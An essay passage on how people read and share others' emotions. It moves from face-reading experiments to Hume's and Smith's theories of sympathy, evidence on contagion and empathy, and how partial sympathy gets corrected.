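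Psychologists also disagree about why infants look at their parents. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the view that infants want information about the situation with the view that they want comfort. An infant who looks to a parent for comfort and sees a terrified face might well stay put without having learned anything about the drop.

### Bargaining with an angry opponent

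Adults can also react to a face in more than one way. Gerben van Kleef, a Dutch social psychologist, developed the theory of emotions as social information to explain how one person's expressions influence what another person does. *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making*, by van Kleef and colleagues, applies the theory to cases such as a salesperson's smile or an opponent's anger at a low offer. The theory describes an inferential route, in which the observer works out what the expression implies, and an affective route, in which the expression changes the observer's mood or how much he likes the other person. The two routes can favor opposite responses. A shop assistant may infer that only a refund will keep an angry customer's business, but dislike the customer too much to offer one. Van Kleef expects inference to have more influence when observers have the time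 and motivation to think.

In experiments published in 2004, Van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead had people negotiate by computer with an opponent who was in fact simulated. Some participants received messages indicating that the opponent was angry, others that he was happy, and others saw no emotion. Participants conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. A second experiment suggested that they took anger as a sign that the opponent was near the limit of what he would accept, and adjusted their demands to match. Anger no longer had this effect when the opponent was already making large concessions. This is hard to explain if anger simply intimidates people, but it makes sense if participants were estimating his limit, because they could now do so from his offers. Since participants read about the emotion instead of seeing a face, the experiments show how people reason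 from an emotion they know about, but not whether they can detect one.

The same facial expression, too, can support opposite conclusions. In the first of five experiments in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, people responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than from a cooperative one. Reverse appraisal explains this. A smile suggests that things are going well for the person smiling, and whether that is good news for the observer depends on what that person wants. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* lists questions that an observer can try to answer from an expression, such as whether the other person likes the current outcome and whether they blame the observer for it.

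### A witness to the act

The observer in the meeting might look at a third person instead of the colleague. If that person winces as the manager speaks, that might make the manager's behaviour look worse. Hess, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *The bidirectional relation of emotion perception and social judgments*, tested this idea in two studies. The first, with 288 participants, dealt with moral violations, and the second, with 245, dealt with acts that were better than morality requires. Participants read short descriptions of behaviour that was moral or immoral, polite or impolite, or merely unusual, each with a picture of someone who had supposedly witnessed the act. They rated both the witness's emotion and the act.

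In both studies the witness's expression influenced how participants judged the act. The act also influenced how they read the expression. This is reasonable, since context helps people interpret a face, but it means they may count the same evidence twice. For example, someone might see a face as angry because the act seems bad, then judge the act to be worse because the face looks angry.

It is also unclear whether participants considered how good a judge the witness was. Hess and colleagues told some of them that the witness was a student of moral philosophy, and this made no consistent difference. Participants may have ignored the detail or doubted that studying moral philosophy makes anyone a better judge of manners and morals.

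Another set of experiments found much less. Defever (2018), in *The Face of Judgment*, asked 248 students to rate how immoral the actions in 16 photographs were, from 0 to 100. Each photograph appeared beside a man's happy, neutral, angry or disgusted face. The average ratings for the four expressions were between 54.3 and 54.8. In the next experiment, 351 students saw a face for half a second before each photograph, and half of them saw blurred photographs, on the theory that people rely more on others' reactions when they can't tell what is happening. The faces again had no significant effect, even with blurred photographs.

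These results don't directly contradict those of Hess and colleagues. Nobody told Defever's students that the man had seen the act, and in the first experiment they were asked to rate only the photograph. A stranger's scowl unrelated to a theft is no evidence about the theft, so the students were right to ignore it. But Defever then played angry or ordinary crowd noise to 613 students and asked them to imagine that the crowd was watching the scene. The angry crowd raised the average rating only from 55.7 to 57.7, which was not statistically significant, although it had a clearer effect on two of the seven photographs. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that a witness's reaction influences moral judgment. Even if it does, none of these experiments tested whether it makes those judgments more accurate.

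### When the face misleads

All of this assumes that people can read faces reasonably well, which psychologists have debated for decades. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a lot between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. People also make similar faces when they feel different things. In the formula, the variation lowers the top of the ratio, and the similarity raises the bottom.

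Other psychologists, including Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, are more optimistic. They argue that observers can reliably identify many emotions if they see enough of the relevant cues, and that research on a few posed photographs misses much of what people express. This is a fair criticism of older studies. But observers are also bad at reading some real, intense expressions. In several experiments, participants could not distinguish the faces of people welcoming a family member back after military deployment from the faces of bystanders at a terrorist attack.

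Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, gave observers richer material from a British television game show. Two contestants each secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpots averaged about $25,600. The researchers cut 88 silent five-second videos of single players learning the result, and asked 93 people which of the four outcomes each player was reacting to. The observers averaged 36.6% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and none got more than 53% right.

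Observers were right 54% of the time about players who had shared the money, but only 16% of the time about players who had both tried to steal it, which is worse than guessing. They usually mistook the second group for players who had cooperated and won. The more confident they were about videos of this group, the less accurate they were. Many observers made the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that they were right.

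Houlihan and colleagues could largely reproduce these errors with a version of the rule above. One group of people had predicted how players would feel after each outcome, and another had rated how the players in the videos seemed to feel. The researchers combined the two sets of answers to calculate which outcome an observer should infer. The results closely matched the observers' guesses, with an agreement score of 0.87 out of 1. A rival model, based on the assumption that people know how players really look after each outcome, scored 0.66. The comparison somewhat favours the first model, because a model based on accurate knowledge will not fit people who are usually wrong. Still, it suggests that observers reason sensibly from mistaken beliefs about how people look when they win or lose.

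The game show players knew that an audience was watching, and may have exaggerated their reactions or hidden their disappointment. People do this in meetings too, and which feelings they think they may show depends partly on where they live. In the tea ceremony study, Hareli and colleagues found that people in Germany and Israel saw more anger in the same angry faces than people in Greece and the United States did, and were better at learning the rule. Greek participants were relatively good at inferring from sadness that someone had broken it. Hareli and colleagues had expected such differences because Germans and Israelis tend to find open anger more acceptable. However, the Israelis took part in a laboratory and the others online, so the samples may differ in more than culture.

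Stereotypes can keep observers from working out what an emotion was a response to. Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann found in 2008 that men who reacted to a failure at work with anger seemed to have higher status than men who reacted with sadness. Women gained no status from anger, because observers attributed it to their personality rather than to what had happened. An observer who does the same with the colleague in the meeting will conclude that she is an angry person and will not consider whether the manager did something to anger her.

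Some people have learned not to show distress, perhaps because others punished or mocked them for it. Suppose the colleague is one of them, and flushes only 20% of the time when someone wrongs her and 15% of the time otherwise. A flush should now raise the observer's estimate from 10% to only about 13%, and a calm face should lower it to about 9.5%, so her face gives him almost no information. If he doesn't know this and uses the original numbers, he will take her calm as good evidence that nothing happened and lower his estimate to 5%. He will then tend to overlook wrongs done to the people who have had the most reason to hide their distress.

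## How sympathy passes a feeling from one person to another

The observer in the meeting could draw all these conclusions about his colleague without feeling anything himself. Hume and Smith wanted to explain what happens when an observer does feel something. *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) points out that both thought people incapable of sympathy could not make moral judgments. But Hume's explanation starts mainly from the other person's feeling, while Smith's starts from her situation. This difference affects how much the observer should trust a feeling he shares.

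### Hume: an idea becomes a feeling

*Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of Hume's *Treatise*, divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas, and his account of sympathy depends on this distinction. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as people have them, while ideas are the fainter copies people use in thinking. The red someone sees in sunshine is an impression, and the red they picture in the dark is an idea. Hume held that the two differ only in force and liveliness. On this view, thinking of anger is a weak version of being angry, and it can become anger if it gets lively enough.

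Hume uses this to explain sympathy. Applied to the meeting, his mechanism has five steps:

1. The observer sees the flush and the silence, and infers the anger that caused them. He now has an idea of anger, which he takes to be hers.
2. He also has an impression of himself, which Hume thinks is always present and as lively as any perception can be.
3. He connects her with himself through resemblance, contiguity (nearness) and causation, which for Hume includes family ties.
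4. These connections carry liveliness from his impression of himself to his idea of her anger.
5. The idea becomes lively enough to turn into anger, and he now feels it himself.

Hume accepted that all this seems to happen instantly and that the person may not notice it. He compared it to the way people can make themselves feel ill by thinking about illness.

Because all human beings resemble one another, the observer can sympathise to some degree with anyone. Sharing a language, country or character makes sympathy easier, and so does being in the same room. As evidence, Hume described men from good families who lose their money and take menial work among strangers. Their relatives still look down on them, and so do their new neighbours. But the relatives are far away and the neighbours are unrelated, so neither group's contempt hurts as much as contempt from relatives close by. Hume added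 that the neighbours don't know how far the men have fallen. That could explain much of the men's relief without his theory.

A feeling can change as it passes between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* gives the example of admiration, which becomes pride in the person who is admired. Another person's feeling can also produce its opposite, through what Hume called comparison. Sayre-McCord retells Hume's example of a person safe on shore, who enjoys being there more when imagining people in a storm at sea. Seeing a distant ship in danger may increase the pleasure. But if the ship comes close enough for the person to see the passengers' faces and hear their cries, pity replaces the pleasure. Hume concluded that a moderately lively idea of someone's suffering leads to comparison and a very lively one to sympathy.

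The weakest part of the mechanism is the claim that a thought and a feeling differ only in liveliness. Sayre-McCord calls this implausible, and the observer can indeed think about his colleague's anger in vivid detail and stay calm. Hume's reliance on an impression of the self is also awkward, because he argued earlier in the *Treatise* that people have no simple idea of a self, only a bundle of changing perceptions. He did distinguish the self as we think about it from the self that our passions concern, but that distinction does not explain where the extra liveliness comes from.

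His moral theory can survive these problems. Sayre-McCord argues that it needs only a regular tendency for ideas of other people's pleasure and pain to produce pleasant and painful feelings. It does not require every feeling to pass from one person to another. Perhaps, for example, nobody can turn the idea of touching sandpaper into the sensation of touching it.

Some unpleasant reactions to another person's feeling are not sympathy. If an observer thinks "she is angry, so this afternoon will be difficult" and gets a headache, her anger has caused his discomfort, but he does not share her anger.

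### Smith: changing places

Hume's friend Smith published his own account twenty years later in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He argued that we can never sense what another person feels, even if that person is our brother being tortured on the rack. We can only imagine ourselves in his place, and doing so makes us feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. Smith thought this also explains why people watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their own bodies.

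Smith's best evidence is how we react to a man in a rage when we don't know what provoked him. We rarely share his anger. We are more likely to side with the people he is shouting at, because we can see the danger they are in but not what they did to him. If the colleague suddenly shouted at her manager, an observer who had missed the manager's remark would probably sympathise with the manager. This is a problem for detecting wrongs by sharing other people's feelings, because anger is the emotion most closely tied to being wronged.

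Smith admitted that grief and joy can seem to spread straight from a face. He thought this happens because a sad face suggests some misfortune and a happy one some good luck, which is enough for a faint response. Even then, he said, we feel little until we know the answer to "What has befallen you?"

If sympathy follows the situation, people should sometimes feel for others what those others don't feel themselves. Smith gives the example of a person who has lost their reason and may laugh and sing, unaware of their condition, while onlookers feel anguish. The onlookers imagine being in that condition and still able to understand it, which Smith concedes may be impossible. People also pity the dead for losing sunlight and the company of their friends, although the dead feel no loss. Smith thinks the living imagine themselves conscious in the grave, and that this illusion is also why people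 fear death.

It is less clear how much of himself the observer should carry into the other person's place. In these examples the spectator keeps his own reason and knowledge. But Sayre-McCord quotes a later passage in which Smith, consoling a man whose only son has died, says that he does not ask how he would feel if he lost a son. He imagines being the other man, with that man's character. Partly because of such differences, philosophers still dispute what Smith meant by sympathy. Nanay notes in *Adam Smith's concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations* that they have read him as describing the simulation of other minds, empathy and, in some examples, emotional contagion.

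Smith also thought that sharing a feeling is pleasant, even when the feeling is grief. People who tell a friend about their troubles may cry harder, but they feel relieved. Hume objected in a letter that if sympathy were always agreeable, a hospital would be a more entertaining place than a ball. Smith replied in his second edition that shared grief is painful, but the pleasure comes from noticing that two people feel alike. *Sympathy for Whom?* (2016) finds four objections in Hume's letter and argues that Smith's theory can answer them all.

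### Mistaken feelings and missing ones

Suppose again that the manager credited the colleague on an earlier slide that she missed, so her anger does not fit the facts. If the observer catches her anger in the way Hume describes, his anger does not fit the facts either, and nothing in the process shows him this. The strength of his anger depends on how lively his idea of hers is and how closely he connects her with himself, not on whether she is right. If he instead imagines himself in her place, as Smith describes, he may remember the slide and find that he isn't angry.

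Smith's method catches her mistake only if the observer keeps his own knowledge. If he also takes on her beliefs, as Smith does with the grieving father, he will share her mistake. But if he relies too much on his own perspective, he may miss what the remark meant to her. For example, he may be new to the team and not know that the manager has done this to her three times before.

Suppose that the manager really did take the credit, but the colleague was reading a message and didn't hear him. She has no anger for anyone to catch, but the observer can still be angry on her behalf. As Fleischacker explains in *Sympathy*, Smith's account allows what people feel on another person's behalf to differ from what she seems to feel. This possibility matters especially for people who have learned to hide their distress, because an observer may still be able to see what is happening to them.

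A feeling that the observer supplies reflects how he sees the situation, and may carry no information about how the other person feels. Smith illustrates this with a mother listening to her sick baby moan. She imagines its helplessness and adds her own fear of what the illness may lead to, while the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. She would be wrong to conclude that the baby is afraid, though she may be right that it is in danger.

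Hume also let sympathy begin with the situation, so the contrast with him is less sharp than it first looks. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he writes that the preparations for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. He would see the bandages and the heated irons and infer the feeling they will cause. In *Of compassion*, he even discusses sympathy with feelings that don't exist, as when people blush for a fool who isn't ashamed or think a murder worse if the victim was asleep.

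Hume explains these cases by habit. Misfortune usually causes sorrow, so an observer who sees the misfortune imagines the sorrow too, despite evidence that this person isn't sad. Hume calls this sympathy "partial" because the observer considers only one side of the case. He treats it as a side effect of a general rule, whereas Smith thinks sympathy normally works this way. Both also think that people feel more for those close to them, and Hume proposes to correct for this with a general point of view, Smith with an impartial spectator.

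### Copying a face

Neither philosopher could test his account. The psychologist Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues developed the best-known modern theory of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. As Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019) describe it in *Making Sense of Emotional Contagion*, the observer unconsciously copies the other person's face, voice and posture. Feedback from his own muscles to his brain then produces the matching emotion, so copying a frown makes him feel worse.

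Isern-Mas and Gomila place Hume close to this theory and Smith further away. But Hume's observer first infers that the colleague is angry, whereas Hatfield's observer needs no idea of anger. Fleischacker also notes that Hume's account does not entirely fit the label "contagion". If Hatfield is right, feelings can spread from expressions, but not in the way Hume thought.

Psychologists have good evidence that people copy expressions, partly from sensors that detect tiny movements in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. They are less certain that copying an expression changes how a person feels. In a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a sort of smile. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. A larger project with about 3,900 people in 19 countries reported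 in 2022 that people who deliberately copied a smile felt somewhat happier, but the results for the pen were inconclusive.

Even if both steps are real, mimicry may not explain contagion. Ursula Hess and Sylvie Blairy found no link between how much people copied an expression and how much of the emotion they caught. Isern-Mas and Gomila argue that mimicry and contagion can each happen without the other, and that contagion depends too much on context to be a reflex. In a 1986 experiment by Janet Bavelas and colleagues, an experimenter appeared to drop a heavy television monitor on his injured finger. Whether onlookers kept wincing depended on whether he was looking at them, which suggests that they winced partly to show him that they understood.

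Wondra's *An Appraisal Theory of Empathy and Other Vicarious Emotional Experiences* (2017) offers an explanation closer to Smith's. When people see a smile, they may infer that something good has happened and smile at that, which would look like copying. Wondra found that people "mimicked" expressions less when they believed the expressions were an unreliable sign of the other person's situation. A pure reflex should not depend on that belief, but people may have a reflex that they can partly suppress.

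Newborns' crying is harder to explain with Smith's account. Marvin Simner reported in 1971 that babies a few days old cried when they heard another newborn cry, but not when they heard other noises. They could hardly have been imagining the other baby's situation, so some feelings, or at least some crying, seem to spread without the imagination Smith described.

### The Facebook experiment

Hatfield's theory is about people who can see or hear each other. In a study published in 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock tested on 689,003 Facebook users whether feelings also spread through written posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. A program counted the positive and negative words in what the users themselves wrote.

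Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. This is some evidence against the idea that friends' good news mostly makes people feel worse by comparison, as it does in some of Hume's examples.

The effects were tiny. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points. Users wrote about 177 words each that week, so that is roughly one fewer positive word for every six people. The largest effect had a *d* of 0.02, compared with 0.15 in replications of the effect of mood on life satisfaction. Kramer and colleagues replied that on a network as large as Facebook, even effects this small add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a reason to care about the total, though the effect on each person is still tiny.

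It is also unclear whether anyone's feelings changed. The program counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so it could misread "not happy" or a sarcastic "great". It measured only what people wrote, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling the same way. For example, someone who sees a run of sad news may decide not to post a joke that day. We also cannot use the experiment to decide between Hume and Smith, because a post such as "my dog died" conveys both a feeling and the situation behind it.

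The ethical objections were mainly about consent. Facebook relied on its general terms of use and neither asked these users to take part nor gave them a way to opt out. The ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent. Defenders pointed out that Facebook already chose which posts people saw, and that the effects were very small. The small effects weaken the charge that the experiment harmed people, but the researchers could not have been sure beforehand that the effects would be small. Their size also does not address the complaint that Facebook tried to change people's moods without asking them.

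### Watching someone in pain

If Hume is right that an idea of a feeling can become the feeling, the brain might respond to another person's pain much as it does to its own. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Electrodes gave painful shocks to either her hand or his, and a signal on a screen showed whose hand was next. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex were active in both cases. Regions that process where and how strongly the body hurts responded mainly to her own shocks. Singer concluded that the women shared the unpleasantness of the pain but not the bodily sensation.

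The women could not see their partners' faces and knew about the pain from the signal, so their response began with knowledge of the situation. That fits Smith's account well, and it also fits Hume's example of a surgical operation. Many people nevertheless took the result as evidence that emotions spread directly from one brain to another.

Researchers also disagree about what the shared activity means. Both regions respond to many things besides pain, including surprising or important events. Each point in a brain scan also covers a huge number of cells, so two different processes can appear in the same place. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues looked for finer patterns of activity. The pattern that tracked people's own pain from heat did not respond when they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, and the pattern that tracked their response to the pictures did not predict their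 own pain. This is strong evidence that feeling pain and seeing another person's injury produce different states, though seeing a picture of a stranger's foot may be very different from sitting next to a partner who is getting shocks.

Markus Rütgen and colleagues found opposing evidence in 2015. They gave people a fake painkiller, which reduced both the pain these people felt from shocks and how much pain they thought another person felt. A drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects. So people's own pain and their response to someone else's seem to share some processes. Smith would expect this too, because if we judge another person's pain by imagining our own, anything that dulls our pain should affect the judgment.

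Pain is also a hard test for Hume's account because he thought that imagination produces passions more easily than other impressions. The evidence suggests that people don't feel a complete copy of another person's pain, but it doesn't settle whether grief or embarrassment passes on more fully.

### Anger that the other person does not feel

Appraisal theory offers a more direct way to test Smith's claim. Wondra proposes that people evaluate another person's situation the same way they evaluate their own. An observer feels a similar emotion if his evaluation matches the other person's, and a different emotion or very little if it doesn't.

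In two studies, Wondra told people about a high school student whom every college had rejected, either because of difficult circumstances or because of a friend's actions. The student blamed circumstances in both versions, so he had no reason to be angry with anyone. People who knew what the friend had done could still feel angry on the student's behalf. They could not have caught this anger from the student, because he didn't feel it.

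The result supports Smith's claim that the situation alone can produce such a feeling. It doesn't show that expressions are unimportant, since the participants were responding to a story rather than to someone in front of them. Their anger also may not be sympathy. Floyd Allport, a psychologist who criticised theories of contagion in 1924, pointed out that if we see our best friend in a fight, we get angry with the enemy because that person is hurting someone we care about, not because we share our friend's anger. Wondra's participants may likewise have decided that the friend behaved badly and become angry about that. If so, their moral judgment came before their anger and can't have resulted from it.

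The evidence suggests that simple good and bad feelings can sometimes spread from expressions alone, but people usually need to know something about the situation before they share a specific emotion such as anger. Smith's account therefore fits the meeting better than Hume's, at least if the observer feels angry and not just uneasy.

### Counting the same distress twice

How people come to share a feeling affects how much evidence it provides. Suppose the observer was looking at his notes when the manager spoke. He looks up and sees two other people at the table looking distressed. As before, he starts with a 10% chance that someone has just wronged the colleague, or odds of 1 to 9. Each witness would look distressed 60% of the time after a wrong and 15% of the time otherwise, a ratio of 4.

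The first witness's distress raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. If the second witness reacted independently, her distress multiplies the odds by 4 again:

(1/9) × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or a probability of 64%

But if she caught the feeling from the first witness, she would look distressed whether or not anyone had been wronged, so her distress has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 31%. Ten people who all caught their distress from one witness provide no more evidence than that witness alone, whereas ten independent witnesses would make a wrong almost certain.

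The observer usually won't know which of these happened, and even a moderate risk of contagion removes most of the value of a second witness. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the second witness automatically copies the first, and she otherwise reacts independently, seeing both distressed raises the probability to only about 38%.

Contagion also hides disagreement. If the second witness would have stayed calm on her own, her calm face would have lowered the observer's estimate from 31% to about 17%. If she catches the first witness's distress instead, the observer loses that evidence and may mistakenly raise his estimate to 64%.

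He can make the same mistake with his own feelings. Suppose he sees the colleague's flushed face, raises his estimate to 31%, and then notices that he feels uneasy. If he caught the unease from her, it adds nothing to what he learned from her face. But contagion happens without his noticing, so he may mistake the unease for his own reaction to what the manager did and count it as a second piece of evidence.

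People who react without copying one another can still be wrong for the same reason. Two witnesses who each imagine themselves in the colleague's place, as Smith describes, may both have missed the earlier slide or dislike the manager. The observer can learn more by asking each of them what happened. A witness who heard the remark can repeat it, but one who only caught the feeling may only be able to say that someone else looked upset.

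## How partial sympathy is corrected

Suppose everyone at the table likes the manager. Each shares his embarrassment more readily than the colleague's anger, so they all make the same mistake. Hume saw that we sympathise more with people who are near or similar to us, and that this threatened his theory. If moral judgment grows out of sympathy, it should weaken with distance as sympathy does. Yet Hume observes in the third book of the *Treatise* that the English approve of the same moral qualities in China as in England, although they feel more for their countrymen.

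### Hume's common point of view

Hume argues that people correct their sympathy for their own position, as they already correct what they see for distance. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful.

If the observer in the meeting is the manager's friend, he sets aside the friendship and anything he stands to gain before judging the manager morally. He then asks what lasting trait the act reveals, because Hume thinks a single act matters morally only as a sign of character. Next he considers the people such a trait usually affects, here the manager and anyone who works for him. He sympathises with the pleasure or pain the trait tends to bring them, and the resulting feeling is the moral one.

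Hume chooses this viewpoint for a practical reason. People have different friends and interests, and these keep changing. If everyone praised and blamed from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss anyone's character. The pleasures and pains of the people around the manager look the same to every observer, so they can serve as a shared standard.

Under this standard, we judge a trait by what it tends to do, whatever its effects in a particular case. Hume writes that "Virtue in rags is still virtue", and we still admire a generous man's generosity when he is in a dungeon and can help nobody.

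People often correct a judgment without their feelings changing to match. Hume says that a diligent servant may arouse more affection than Marcus Brutus, whom he calls a renowned patriot, but we don't say that the servant is the better man. We know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him. When people can't change a feeling, they at least correct their language. Hume did not expect the correction to change their conduct either. He writes that a badly planned house may displease him on its owner's behalf, though he would refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

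This correction creates a difficulty for Hume's theory, because an observer who condemns a manager he still warmly likes is not expressing what he feels at that moment. Hume says we know from reflection that a crime in a history book would anger us as much as one in our own neighbourhood if it were equally close. But that is a belief about what we would feel, and a rationalist can say that we reached it by reasoning. Hume could reply that someone who had never felt sympathy would have nothing to correct. He can then still treat feeling as the standard for moral judgment, but he must admit that many individual judgments are calculations about feelings.

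Philosophers also dispute whether the common point of view tells people what they ought to feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that it only brings people's sentiments closer to what is average and widely accepted in their society. If everyone in an office admires managers who grab credit, their agreement does little to show that those managers deserve admiration. Hume's method requires them to consider the subordinates, which gives some protection against this kind of error, but people who share a prejudice may all imagine the subordinates' feelings wrongly.

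### Extensive sympathy

Ordinary sympathy, as Hume first describes it, conveys only what the other person feels now. That makes pity puzzling, because if another person's misery makes us miserable, we would expect to dislike the sight of them, and sometimes we do. In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume explains why we often want to help instead.

Cunningham (2004), in *The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy*, describes Hume's view that when someone's misery strikes us with great force, our idea of it has more liveliness than it needs to become a feeling. The extra liveliness spreads to related ideas about the person's past, future and possible circumstances, and turns some of these into feelings too. We then feel pleasure at the person's good fortune as well as pain at their bad fortune, which Hume calls extensive sympathy. People who love someone have the same pattern of feelings, and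 Hume thinks the mind moves easily from this sympathy to love.

Weak sympathy does not spread in this way. We share a little of the person's discomfort and nothing else, and we may feel contempt as a result. Hume claims that people look down on a moderately poor peasant but feel goodwill towards a beggar whose misery is extreme or "painted in very lively colours".

Hume says that if he saw a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses, sympathy would move him to run and help. The sleeper is not yet in pain, so the liveliness of Hume's idea of that pain must come from the sight of the horses.

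Extensive sympathy makes concern last longer and reach further into one person's life, but it does not make concern impartial. It depends on how vividly the suffering strikes us, so it favours whoever is in front of us. Hume later writes that our sentiments of virtue depend on "extensive sympathy", and some scholars, including Jennifer Herdt, take him to mean the same process. Cunningham argues that the phrase has changed meaning by the third book, where it refers to sympathy reaching many people. This seems right, because Hume treats the earlier kind as exceptional and says it takes a great effort of imagination, so it could hardly support everyday judgments about strangers.

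### Smith's impartial spectator

In Smith's account, an observer judges another person's feeling by imagining himself in that person's place and comparing what he would feel there with what the person actually feels. If the two roughly match, he approves of the feeling as proper, meaning suited to its cause. If the colleague screams at her manager for ten minutes over one slide, the observer may go along with some anger but not with that much.

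The observer's own reaction could be biased, so the comparison needs a better judge. Smith's impartial spectator is an imagined person who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome. In a passage reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, Smith says we judge ourselves the same way, approving of our own conduct by sharing the approval of a "supposed equitable judge". He thought people could not learn to judge themselves alone. Someone who grew up without company could no more think about the merit of his own feelings than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either.

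Smith knew that sympathy for distant people is weak. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some sad remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributed this horror to conscience, which he described as a spectator within, who shows the man that he is only one person among many. He thought benevolence was too weak to explain it.

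Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, uses an everyday case to show what Smith's comparison adds. Paul helps John carry his belongings to a new apartment. When Paul moves, John refuses to help because he would rather watch the television that Paul dragged up the stairs. Our disapproval of John follows the resentment that would make sense in Paul's position, rather than the displeasure Paul happens to feel. If Paul had never helped John and they were not close, he might be just as displeased, but we would think he had no right to complain. And if Paul were so good-natured that he shrugged off the refusal, we would still disapprove of John.

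### A charming thief and an unlikeable victim

Suppose a funny, generous man steals a week's wages from a mean, quarrelsome neighbour, who finds out and makes an ugly scene. Most people who know them both would rather spend an evening with the thief, and their uncorrected sympathy may well go to him.

On Hume's account, an observer looks past his own amusement and considers how the thief's character affects everyone who deals with him. The observer still approves of the thief's charm, since Hume counts wit and an easy manner as virtues because they please other people directly. But he disapproves of the dishonesty, which is a vice because people who live near a thief suffer for it, even if the victim is bad-tempered.

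The case is harder for Hume if the thief is poor and the victim is a miser who will hardly miss the money, because sympathy with the two men might then favour the theft. Hume accepts that a single act of justice can do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one. He answers that property is useful as a general scheme, so the observer must sympathise with the whole society that depends on it, which takes much more than reading a person's face.

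Smith's observer asks whether an impartial spectator could go along with the thief's motive, and then how much resentment the spectator would feel in the victim's place. The theft is wrong because the spectator cannot share a wish for money strong enough to justify taking it from someone else, but can share resentment at losing a week's wages. If the victim's rage is excessive, Smith can say so without excusing the thief. His method separates judging the theft from judging the rage more easily than Hume's does. It also works if the victim never notices the loss.

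Neither method guarantees a good result. An observer who dislikes the victim may imagine a spectator who dislikes him too.

People seem to judge a wrong more mildly when they feel for the person who did it. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* reports an experiment in which 27 participants rated an unfair 90–10 division of money. When the researchers had led them to feel concern for the person responsible, their average fairness rating was 2.16, compared with 1.15 otherwise, and their moral outrage was 4.94 rather than 6.30. The sample is small, and people may sometimes be right to soften when they learn more about a wrongdoer, but the division was the same in both conditions.

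Charming thieves may be unusual, though. In one study from *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, participants who read about people harming others consistently felt more empathy for the victim than for the person who caused the harm. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* reports that people who saw a more moving statement about a crime's effects felt somewhat more empathy for the victim (5.44 against 5.10) and clearly more for the victim's fiancée (5.14 against 4.46). A victim with nobody to speak movingly for him would presumably receive less empathy.

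### The child on the waiting list

In a well-known experiment published in 1995, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether empathy can lead people to act unfairly. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About 33% of the objective group moved her up, compared with 73% of those who had imagined her feelings.

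In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to pleasant or unpleasant tasks. Those who felt empathy for one person were more likely to favour that person, but they agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. Hume would have recognised this pattern of impartial judgement alongside partial feelings and choices.

Group membership has similar effects. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues scanned male football fans as they watched other fans receive painful shocks. The anterior insula, one of the regions from the earlier studies of shared pain, responded more strongly when the victim supported the participant's own team. Participants were also more willing to take some of the shocks for a fellow supporter.

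Similarity does not explain all of these preferences. In a study Batson describes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), participants reported less concern on average for a student in need (4.25) than for a child (5.42), a dog (5.22) or a puppy (4.84). People also seem to respond to vulnerability, which is another kind of partiality, though perhaps an easier one to defend.

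### One victim or many

Critics of empathy often cite the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one known person than to many anonymous ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the standard source. In one of its experiments, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

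Small and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by telling people about it. This reduced giving to the identified victim without increasing giving to the others, so the total fell. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that pointing out partiality will widen people's sympathy.

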